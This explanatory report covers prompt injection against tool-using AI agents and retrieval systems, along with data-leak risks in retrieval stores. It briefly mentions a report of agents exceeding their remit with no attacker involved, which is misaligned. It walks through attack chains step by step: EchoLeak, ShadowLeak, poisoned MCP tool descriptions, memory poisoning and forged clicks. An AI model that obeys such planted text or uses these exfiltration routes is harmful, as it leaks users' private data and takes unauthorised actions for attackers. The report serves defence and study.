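# Security of tool-using AI models and of retrieval designs that limit what they can expose

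## What is a tool-using model, and why can text it reads give it orders?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what text should come next. It produces its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. On its own, it can only produce text. A tool-using model sits inside a larger system that turns some of its output into actions, such as searching a database, opening a file, sending an email or paying a bill.

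Much of the text such a system processes comes from people other than its developer or user, such as email senders, web page owners or colleagues who share a document. Security researchers call this untrusted content. If one of these people writes an instruction into the text, the model may carry it out with the user's access rights.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. A user asks an office assistant to summarise her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. One email, from an attacker, contains a line telling the assistant to forward a different message to an outside address. The user never sees this line, and if the assistant obeys it, the message leaves the company.

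### The agent loop

The model in this example never accesses the mailbox directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a tool call, a structured request for outside software to run a named function with given arguments, and the developer's application decides whether to run the function. An agent is a model in a loop that calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. For the email assistant, the loop works as follows.

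1. The application assembles the first input. This contains a system message with the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and a description of each tool: its name, what it does and which arguments it takes. OpenAI's *Function calling* notes that the descriptions go into the system message, in a syntax that the model has met in training, and take up input tokens like any other text.
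2. The model replies with a tool call. It names the function that reads the inbox and fills in the arguments, for instance a date range, in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.
3. The application parses the call and runs the function. Only here does anything happen outside the model.
4. The application appends the result, in this case the text of the emails, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
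5. The model either makes another tool call, such as one to send the summary, or writes a final answer. The application repeats the steps until the final answer comes.

Each message in the conversation has a role that marks its source: system, user, assistant (the model's own output) or tool. Providers label tool results differently. OpenAI's interface gives them their own type, while Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* tells developers to return them in a message with the role "user", inside a block that identifies them as a tool result. Providers also run some tools, such as web search, on their own servers. The results then usually reach the model before the developer's application, so the developer cannot inspect them first.

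Costa and colleagues write the loop down formally, and the notation makes the weak point easy to find. Let *h* be the conversation so far and *F* the set of available tools. The model *M* is a function that maps the pair (*h*, *F*) either to a tool call or to a final answer. A tool *f* takes the current state *d* of the outside world and some arguments *a*, and returns a new state *d*′ and a result *r*, which is a string of text. One turn of the simplest agent is then:

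- *M*(*h*, *F*) = call *f* with *a*
- *f*(*d*, *a*) = (*d*′, *r*)
- *h*′ = *h*, followed by the call, followed by *r*

The next action is *M*(*h*′, *F*), and *h*′ contains *r*, so whoever wrote *r* has supplied part of the input the model uses to choose its next tool call. In the email case, *r* includes the attacker's line, and *F* includes a function that sends mail. The planner is the part of an agent that decides which tool call comes next. In this simplest design, it passes every result to the model in full and makes every call the model requests.

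### Retrieval-augmented generation

Several years of email or a company's archive may be too long to fit into a model's input. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages from a store and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They combined the knowledge a model stores in its weights during training, called parametric memory, with an external memory it can search. Knowledge in the weights is hard to update and has no record of its source. On question-answering and writing tasks, the combined system produced more specific and more factual text than a comparable model that relied on its weights alone.

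A RAG pipeline has one stage that prepares the documents and another that runs with every question. In the first stage, software splits each document into chunks. By default, OpenAI's *Vector Stores* uses chunks of at most 800 tokens and repeats 400 tokens between neighbouring chunks, so that a sentence cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next. A separate model then turns each chunk into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers, or vector. Passages with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The system stores these vectors in an index.

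When a question arrives, the system embeds it in the same way and looks for the chunks whose vectors lie closest. A common measure is cosine similarity. For two vectors *q* and *c* it is

cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (|*q*| |*c*|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI's retrieval guide gives an example with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question and scores 65%. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares many words and scores only 28%. The retrieval component, the software between the model and the store, ranks the chunks by such scores and hands back the best, ten at most by default in OpenAI's service. The application inserts them into the model's input beside the question.

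The score measures closeness of topic regardless of who wrote the chunk, so an attacker's email about the project can rank as high as one from the manager. Once in the input, the email occupies the same position as *r* in the agent loop. A planted passage can also do harm without containing an order, because a false statement can make the answer wrong.

### From SQL injection to prompt injection

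On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which the language model GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in the sentence instead. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection, after an older attack on databases. In those examples, the person who typed the text was also the model's user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker with no access to the system could place instructions in material that the system was likely to fetch later, and called this indirect prompt injection ("injection" for short).

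Their paper sorts the routes by how the text arrives. An attacker can publish a web page and wait for a search to find it, send an email that an assistant will process, or trick a user into copying and pasting the text. The instruction can also be invisible to people. Greshake and colleagues found that hidden text on the current web page affected Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, when it was open in the browser's sidebar. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), an attacker may want to make unauthorised tool calls, steal protected data, distort the model's reasoning or output, or exhaust computing resources. Moving private data to a place where an attacker can read it is called exfiltration, and the forwarded email is an example.

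The older attack is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose a website builds a query by pasting whatever a visitor types between two quotation marks. If the visitor types a closing quotation mark and then a command, the value ends early and the database runs the rest as code. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the developer writes a placeholder where the visitor's text will go. The database sets the query's structure before the text is inserted, so it treats the text only as a value and can't run any of it as a command.

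*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places both attacks in a family of faults that arise when control and data share a channel. The family includes buffer overflows, in which attacker data spills into memory that steers a program, and cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a web page's code. According to the paper, engineers contained those two faults by changing the structure of the system, while attempts to recognise bad input did much less.

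The fix for SQL injection does not work for language models, because it depends on a formal grammar. A database can separate a command from a value because SQL defines where each begins and ends. English has no such rule, and an order can be phrased as a question, a polite remark or a note to a colleague. The model also has no stage at which a parser could apply such a rule. It receives the system message, the request and the emails as a single sequence of tokens and runs one computation over all of them. David C describes this difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, where he writes that inside a model there is only ever a "next token".

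Willison at first hoped for an interface with two slots, one for instructions and one for data. One GPT-3 model already had them and could still be attacked through the data slot. By April 2023 he judged the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture. He had also argued in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that a partial cure was not enough, because a protection that works 99% of the time only delays the attacker who finds the remaining 1%, and every new version of a model may open gaps that the old one did not have.

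Roles are the closest thing current models have to a second slot. Developers train models to give system messages the most authority and to treat tool results as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much role markers affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of each of five roles, then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the activations. Since the wording was the same in every role, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Passages in the style of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the markers of a user message. In this conversation, the scores depended on the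 style of the text and hardly at all on the markers.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. That is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also tested the effect of style directly. In a related attack with forged reasoning, they had a model reword the planted text to remove its characteristic style while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

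The evidence supports the conclusion that the markers around a stranger's message do not reliably stop the model from treating it as the user's request, which is enough to guide someone building an email assistant now. The evidence does not rule out a future model that can keep orders and data apart. David C writes only that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully cured.

### The confused deputy

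Security engineers called a related fault the "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own system directory because it kept a file of usage statistics there. Users could also tell the compiler where to write debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

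A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its rights for them. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources. It had the company's permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write output, but no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. No user had a capability for the billing file, so no user could direct the compiler to it.

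The email assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the user's right to read and send mail, and it takes in text from strangers who don't have that right. Hardy's compiler could be repaired because its programmers knew, at each line of code, whose file they meant to write. But a model that mistakes a stranger's sentence for its user's request would still attach the user's authority to it. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to limit what a confused one can do, using safeguards that don't depend on a model.

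### What the attacker is assumed to control

Claims about defences are hard to compare unless they assume the same attacker. Narisetty and colleagues set out the threat model that most of the research now shares. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, such as incoming email, a web page or a stored document. The attacker also knows how the system works, including its defences, and can refine the text over repeated attempts, but has no access to the model's weights or to any software that enforces rules around the model.

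The system message and the user's own request count as trustworthy. Costa and colleagues also trust the tool descriptions. They assume that the attacker cannot read the exchange between application and model but can observe the effects of some tool calls. For example, a search on the public web may appear in the visitor statistics of a site that the attacker runs, so even a tool that only reads can leak information.

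These assumptions can fail, for example when a user pastes text from a stranger's web page into a request. The untrusted text is then in the trusted part of the input, and no rule that trusts the user will catch it.

### AgentDojo and the measures of success

The most common test bed is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces with dummy data and working tools. Each test pairs a user task, such as summarising a day's appointments, with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. The attacker's text is placed where an outsider could really have put it, such as the body of an email, and where the agent will read it while doing the user's task. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing each user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 629 security cases.

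| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

After each run, a short program checks the state of the environment, for example whether a particular email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues rejected the easier option of using a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

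The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes. AgentDojo measures utility both without attacks and under attack. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent finishes the user's task without harmful side effects. If the email assistant sends the summary but also forwards the stolen message, the attack counts as a success and the user's task counts as a failure. Both measures are needed to judge a system, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero.

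A report of an attack's success rate should also state the number of attempts. An attacker who can send one email can send twenty, and if each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The 2024 results are dated, but they show what affects an attack's success rate. Every model solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks, even without an attack. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Against GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, a general-purpose attack succeeded in 45.8% of cases. Addressing the model and the user by their correct names raised this to 47.7%, while guessing the user's name wrong cut it to 23.2%. In 17% of cases, the tools required for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. The email assistant has this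 problem because it must deliver its summary with the same function that the attacker wants to use.

Researchers still rely on the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four environments, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 task combinations. The second paper also describes a useful control, in which the model receives the injection task openly, as if the user had asked for it. A model that fails even then cannot do the task, which could be mistaken for resistance to the attack.

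The main weakness lies in how people use AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues object that many later papers have run only the attacks that came with it, and have then presented resistance to those attacks as resistance to attackers in general. A defence that resists a fixed attack may still fail against an adaptive one, which is designed or optimised with knowledge of the defence. For example, Debenedetti and colleagues tried repeating the user's request after every tool result. This worked reasonably well against their fixed attack, but they expected it to fail against an attacker who knew about the repetition and wrote the planted text to allow for it. Even choosing the best of four stock wordings for each task raised the attack's success rate by another 10%. They therefore designed the benchmark so that others could add new attacks.

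## What can go wrong when a model can call tools and query databases?

An injection does harm mainly through the agent's tools. If the email assistant could read mail but not send it, it could not follow the attacker's instruction to forward a message. The damage therefore depends heavily on the rights the developer gave each tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives two extreme cases. A model on a machine cut off from the network cannot send data out by itself, even if someone trained malicious behaviour into its weights, while a clean model with too many rights can do substantial damage when planted text misleads it.

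### What an attacker can gain

| Attacker's gain | Rights the agent must have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action | A tool that acts for the user: send, buy, book, pay | The agent orders goods that nobody wanted |
| Exfiltration | Read access to private data, and some way to reach an outside address | The agent forwards a confidential email |
| Altered or deleted records | Write or delete rights on files or database tables | A coding agent erases a folder |
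| Wasted resources | Many turns or paid calls without a limit | The agent repeats a search for hours |
| Persistence | Write access to a memory that later sessions read | A false "preference" steers next month's task |

Planted text can also simply make an answer false, which requires no tool beyond the search that fetched it.

An attacker doesn't need to learn any secret to cause an unauthorised action. The agent is using the user's own login, so the bank or shop sees a valid one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. Hardy's compiler similarly had permission to write to the billing file but no good reason to do so.

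Write access makes losses harder to undo. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a coding agent connected to web search. One injection on a web page could make the agent publish the contents of the user's directory or erase it.

A database tool has the rights of the account it logs in with. If that account has full rights and the tool runs any SQL the model writes, a prompt injection can make the model read every table, change or delete rows, and run queries slow enough to delay other users. A read-only account prevents the changes, but an attacker can still steal data from every table the account can read. Parameterised queries don't help here, because the model writes the whole query and the query is valid.

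Wasted resources sound like the mildest item, but long runs are expensive because every turn of the agent loop resends the whole conversation. If each turn adds *k* tokens, then *n* turns process

*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *k n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens in total. A run of 100 turns therefore processes about 92 times as many tokens as a run of 10, before any discount for repeated text. An attacker who can keep the agent trying can run up the bill without stealing anything.

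### Why three ordinary rights are dangerous together

Willison (2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Each looks reasonable by itself, and most useful assistants have all three. If an assistant can access private data but reads no untrusted content, an attacker has no way to give it instructions. If it reads untrusted content but has no private data, the attacker can instruct it but has nothing to steal. If it has both but can't communicate externally, it can reveal the data only to its owner.

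Of the three conditions, the outward channel covers the most cases. Any tool that makes a web request can send data out, because the agent can put the data in the address it requests. Willison points out that data can leave when an image loads or when the user clicks a link.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

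- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering anything outside the conversation, such as a booking or a file. If a task requires all three properties, the agent should at least have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta gives the example of an assistant much like the one in the previous section. Removing any one of the three properties stops the theft, but each removal has a different drawback.

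| Property removed | How | What the user loses | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, untrusted content | Read mail only from trusted senders | Summaries of mail from strangers | Take over a trusted sender's account, or get a trusted sender to forward the text |
| B, private data | Run in a test environment with no real mailbox | Nearly all the value of an email assistant | Send unwanted mail through the tool |
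| C, outward channel | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Speed, and some automation | Distort the summary, or find an outward channel that the developer missed |

To steal private data with planted instructions, an attacker needs the instructions to reach the model, the model to reach the data, and the data to get out. Completely removing any one of these steps prevents leaks by that path, however readily the model obeys. Training the model to ignore planted instructions only makes one step less likely to succeed.

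The same choice looks different in other products. In Meta's example, a travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so a person confirms each booking, and the assistant may not open addresses it composed itself, since those could contain the details. A research agent that browses freely runs in a browser with no logged-in accounts. For an internal coding agent with access to production systems, Meta would filter all incoming data by author. An agent's configuration can also change during a session. It might first browse the web without private access, then permanently lose the ability to send data out before it opens internal systems. The web text is still in its input, but can no longer cause the agent to send anything out.

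The rule is weaker against harms other than data theft. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objects that it treats untrusted input combined with the power to change state as safe, although the pair can do harm without any private data. For example, an agent might read reviews and be able to press a purchase button. Meta could reply that a shop account with a stored card is a sensitive system, which would give the agent all three properties. But then the rule's protection depends almost entirely on how a developer defines "sensitive". Meta concedes that people may confirm warnings blindly, and that there may be nobody to ask when a task runs in the background.

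Limiting how it can send data out probably keeps an email assistant most useful, and vendors have tended to choose this approach. Willison lists leaks of this type in fourteen products between April 2023 and February 2025, and writes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left. However, it is difficult to find every such route.

### EchoLeak

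Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email, files and chats. In early 2025 it could not send email, and people outside the company could not ask it questions. But researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending one email, a flaw they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the chain of steps in the attack and its timeline.

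1. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. Its instructions read as if they were meant for the employee, and a Microsoft classifier, a program trained to spot injections, let them pass.
2. Later the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot's retrieval component searched the mailbox along with the company's documents and fetched the email automatically. The attacker improved the odds with a long email on many workplace subjects. Once the software had split it into chunks, some chunk was likely to lie close to whatever the employee asked.
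3. The model's input now held the stranger's text beside private material. The model followed the planted instructions, picked out the most sensitive item it could find, and wrote it into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser displayed the answer and tried to load the image. That request carried the secret out.

The attack had to get past two more safeguards between the third step and the fourth. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The web page also had a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a browser may load material. One listed domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the browser sent its request to that service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

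Only the final version of the attack was "zero-click". The first version required the employee to click a link, and another required them to accept an invitation to a website. Aim Labs eventually found a version that required neither. The employee still had to use Copilot, but that is normal work at a company that has bought it. The attack could leak anything in the model's input at the time, including earlier chat messages and retrieved files.

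Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. All three of Willison's conditions were present, but the only way Copilot could send data out was by displaying its answer. A developer who checked Copilot's tools for one that sends messages would therefore have missed this channel.

The attack's discoverers give different answers on whether a customer could have stopped it by removing untrusted content. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter page of questions and answers, mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. The two statements may describe different dates, since Reddy and Gujral attribute options of this kind to Microsoft's later patches.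 In either case, the default settings left companies exposed.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. The record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), contains two severity scores on a scale from 0 to 10: 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Both come from the same formula and share a value of 3.9 for ease of attack. Microsoft judged that the flaw reached beyond Copilot's own security boundary and allowed slight tampering as well as theft, for an impact of 4.7. The NVD judged neither to be the case and arrived at 3.6. The formula adds the two values, and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the attack crosses a boundary:

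- Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3
- NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

So the two bodies agree that the attack was easy and that the loss of secrecy was serious. They disagree about where Copilot ends.

Nobody has reported an EchoLeak attack on a customer. Aim Labs writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and three days after publication the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known injection to achieve concrete data theft in a production system, but the theft occurred in the researchers' own test. The test shows that one patient team can get past several imperfect barriers in a row. Gruss of Aim Security told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points along the chain, and blamed the failure on the unpredictability of AI and the size of the area to defend.

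### ShadowLeak

EchoLeak's last step took place in the employee's browser, where the company's own defences might have seen it. In 2025, the security firm Radware demonstrated an attack that those defences could not see. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a user who has connected the agent to Gmail and asks for research on the day's emails. One email contains instructions in text too small or too pale to notice. Following them, the agent finds an employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox and uses its own browsing tool to open a URL that contains both.

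The request leaves from OpenAI's servers, so it doesn't pass through the network filters at the user's company, and nothing appears on the user's screen. Radware also found no limit on which addresses the tool could open, whereas the EchoLeak attack had to bypass a list of allowed addresses.

At first, the agent recognised plain requests to send personal data as malicious, and it would search for a suspicious address instead of opening it. Radware rewrote the attack several times before it worked. The firm says the attack then succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. It reported the flaw on 18 June. OpenAI fixed it by early August and acknowledged it on 3 September.

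### Tool servers and poisoned descriptions

Microsoft and OpenAI at least chose which tools their products had, but many users now choose their own through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Someone runs an MCP server that offers a few functions, and the user's application adds the server's descriptions of them to the model's input.

This makes the three conditions easy to meet by accident. One server gives access to private files, a second fetches web pages, a third posts messages, and no vendor has reviewed the combination. A single server can also meet all three. Willison's example is GitHub's official server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders can see them.

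Attackers can also put instructions in a tool's description. Costa and colleagues trust tool descriptions in their threat model, but with MCP a stranger may have written them. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) demonstrated such an attack on Cursor, a widely used coding agent. The researchers built a server with a tool that adds two numbers and connected it to Cursor. The tool's description contained hidden instructions to read files from the user's computer first and pass the contents along with the numbers. Cursor's agent read a private login key and a file that typically holds credentials for other services, and sent both to the server. Cursor did ask the user to approve the call, but its dialogue box showed a simplified version in which the key was not visible.

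In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected an agent to both a trustworthy email server and the malicious addition server. The addition tool's description contained a false rule about the email tool. When the user asked the agent to email a named person, it sent the email to the attacker's address without ever calling the addition tool. A log of which tools had run would therefore have listed only the trusted email tool, and the wrong recipient was visible only in the arguments of the call.

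A server can become malicious after a user approves it, because its owner can change a tool's description later. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull" and compares it to software packages that turn malicious in an update. PolicyLayer describes the team's demonstration from the same month, in which a server first offered a harmless "fact of the day" tool. At the second launch, the server supplied a new description, and the agent then used a separate, genuine WhatsApp server to forward the user's chat history to the attacker's number.

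Invariant Labs recommends that the application show users each tool's full description and store a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Checking the hash would reveal a rug pull but not the attack in the addition tool, whose description was malicious from the start. Few users will read every description suspiciously enough to notice such an attack. For that case, Invariant Labs recommends stricter limits on what data may flow between servers.

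Poisoned descriptions also make the Rule of Two harder to apply. A developer may overlook that an agent receives untrusted input when it loads tool descriptions from a server someone else controls, even if the agent has no access to email or the web.

### Memory that outlasts the attack

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or a summary of earlier work. The application loads these notes into the model's input at the start of a later task. If an attacker uses an injection to add a sentence to the notes, that sentence can reach the model in later tasks without the original page or email.

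Unit 42, the research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. According to Automation Switch's summary of the test, an agent visited a web page that the attacker controlled, and the instructions planted there ended up in the automatic summary of the session, which the service can keep as memory for up to 365 days. In a later session, the agent put the user's booking information into a web address and requested that address without telling the user. Unit 42 ran the test with Amazon's optional guardrails switched off, and Amazon responded that switching them on mitigates this attack.

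An attack may work without giving the model an instruction. In August 2026, the security research group Forcepoint X-Labs published a threat model in which an agent stores hidden web text as a "fact". According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the agent may then rely on it in unrelated tasks weeks later.

Memory that persists between sessions undermines any rule applied to each session separately. An agent might read the web in one session without access to private data, then have private data and a way to send it out in a later session where it reads no new untrusted text. Each session satisfies the Rule of Two, but memory can carry an attacker's instructions from the first to the second and complete the attack chain. The rule holds only if the developer treats a memory as untrusted whenever untrusted text could have influenced it.

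Cleaning up is also harder, because deleting the attacker's email or replacing the model leaves the planted text in memory. Matsuoka adds that restoring a backup can bring that text back.

Matsuoka also considers planted text that spreads, when one agent writes it into a message or shared memory that another agent reads. Take two kinds of agent, and let *b*ᵢⱼ be the average number of agents of kind *i* that one compromised agent of kind *j* goes on to compromise. The long-run growth factor per round is then the larger eigenvalue of this two-by-two table,

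λ = ½ [ *b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂ + √((*b*₁₁ − *b*₂₂)² + 4*b*₁₂*b*₂₁) ].

The attack dies out on average if λ is below 1. In Matsuoka's example, neither kind of agent could sustain the spread within its own group, since *b*₁₁ and *b*₂₂ are both below 1, but traffic between the groups raises λ to 1.092, or about 9% growth per round. Isolating the agents and restricting what they can store lowers λ to 0.381. The inputs are assumptions, not measurements, but the example shows why testing each kind of agent separately could miss the problem.

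### Attacks in 2026 and evidence from live websites

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes attacks on agents that four research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. One attack, on Anthropic's browser assistant Claude for Chrome, used no planted text. The assistant has nine built-in tasks, such as reading Gmail, which start when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that the assistant never checked whether a click was real, so any other browser extension with access to Anthropic's site could forge one. TechRadar reports that the tasks also include changing sales records in Salesforce. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 under default settings, and 9.6 if the user had let the assistant act without asking.

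The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version and confirmed the fault. In the default mode, an approval box appeared before the forged task ran. Anthropic had restricted a related route in May but had not patched this one as of 14 July. The browser marks forged clicks as untrusted, so a conventional check would have stopped them. Anyone who can start an agent can use its rights, even if the model resists every injection.

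A paper published on 6 July by researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the firm Largosoft describes an attack in which the planted text contains no instructions. FPT IS's *Agent Data Injection* explains that the attacker instead falsifies small facts the agent relies on, such as who sent an email, which button has which identifier, or whether an earlier step has already run. In one example, a user asks for a summary of product reviews, and a fake review leads the agent to press the purchase button as if this were part of the user's task. A filter that searches for instructions may therefore miss the attack.

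In August the security firm Adversa AI showed that xAI's Grok web chat could leak data to an attacker's server after a user asked for a summary of an ordinary web page. Adversa told The Hacker News that it had tried the attack 20 times since June and succeeded eight times, or 40%. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. Even the lower figure would be serious for a page that many people visit. In its write-up, Adversa reported no use of the attack by criminals.

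All of these were researchers' attacks. Agents have also exceeded their remit with no outside attacker involved, as METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*

There is less evidence of real attackers. Forcepoint X-Labs found ten injections on live websites in April 2026, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Confirm 10 Live Indirect Prompt Injections Targeting AI Agents*. The attackers hid them using near-transparent text or letters one pixel high. One was written to delete files, another to send $5,000 through PayPal, and a third to extract a secret access key. These match three of the gains in the table above: altered records, unauthorised action and exfiltration. Forcepoint found the injections partly by searching for them, so the count doesn't measure how common they are. The presence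 of an injection on a page also doesn't mean that any agent obeyed it. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

Matsuoka's grading of evidence helps distinguish these cases. Level A is a controlled demonstration, level B is a weakness observed in a real product, level C is a confirmed incident or malicious artefact outside the laboratory, and level D is conjecture. Unit 42's memory test fits level A, and EchoLeak and ShadowLeak fit level B. Forcepoint's pages are harder to classify because the intent was plainly malicious but nobody has confirmed a victim. In evidence up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no documented case of the most elaborate scenario, in which a dormant instruction spreads through many agents and later triggers destruction that backups cannot repair.

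## Is private data safer in a retrieval store than in the model's weights?

A company that wants a model to use its private documents can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the documents so that their content goes into the weights. Or it can keep the documents in a retrieval store and use RAG. The store is the better place for most secrets if software in front of it controls who can read what. Without this control, a store can leak about as much as the weights do, and in some tests it leaked more.

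### Memorisation and storage

Training adjusts a model's weights to predict its training text. The model may then be able to reproduce some of that text, which researchers call memorisation. An attacker can test for it by entering the start of a document and letting the model continue. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, did this with GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model whose training data includes emails from the failed energy company Enron. These emails are public, so researchers often use them as a stand-in for private mail. Given the first 100 tokens of each of 1,000 training examples, the model closely matched the rest in 213 cases. Earlier research, summarised by Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, found that extraction is easier with larger models, longer prompts and text that occurs many times in the training data.

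The weights don't store each document separately, so no software can withhold one document from one user. Deletion is hard for the same reason. The developer must retrain the model without the document or use an "unlearning" method, which adjusts the weights to suppress a fact and may damage related knowledge. In a retrieval store, an administrator can delete a record, correct it or hide it from some users without changing the model.

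*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a model that fetched passages from a database of up to about two trillion tokens while it wrote. RETRO performed comparably to GPT-3 on a broad collection of text with 25 times fewer parameters. The paper was early to warn that a model with access to its whole training set could copy from it directly, and to suggest that an operator could erase the retrievable data later. It also proposed training the weights to hold no private information and supplying that information from a database at the time of use. RETRO's own database, however, contained the text its weights were trained on, so erasing a passage there would leave whatever the weights had memorised.

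### How a stored secret reaches the output

*Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), the first study of privacy in such systems, used a design called the nearest-neighbour language model. Unlike ordinary RAG, this design mixes a prediction from the store into the output probabilities, so the store's influence is easy to calculate.

Each entry in the store pairs a context, saved as a vector, with the token that followed it in the original text. When the model has to continue a text *x*, the system finds the *k* entries whose contexts lie closest to *x*. Each entry votes for its own next token *w*ᵢ, and its vote shrinks with its distance *d*ᵢ:

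*p*(neighbours) for token *y* ∝ sum of exp(−*d*ᵢ / *t*) over the entries with *w*ᵢ = *y*

Here *t* is a constant that sets how fast the votes shrink. The system then combines this with the model's own prediction:

*p* = λ · *p*(neighbours) + (1 − λ) · *p*(model)

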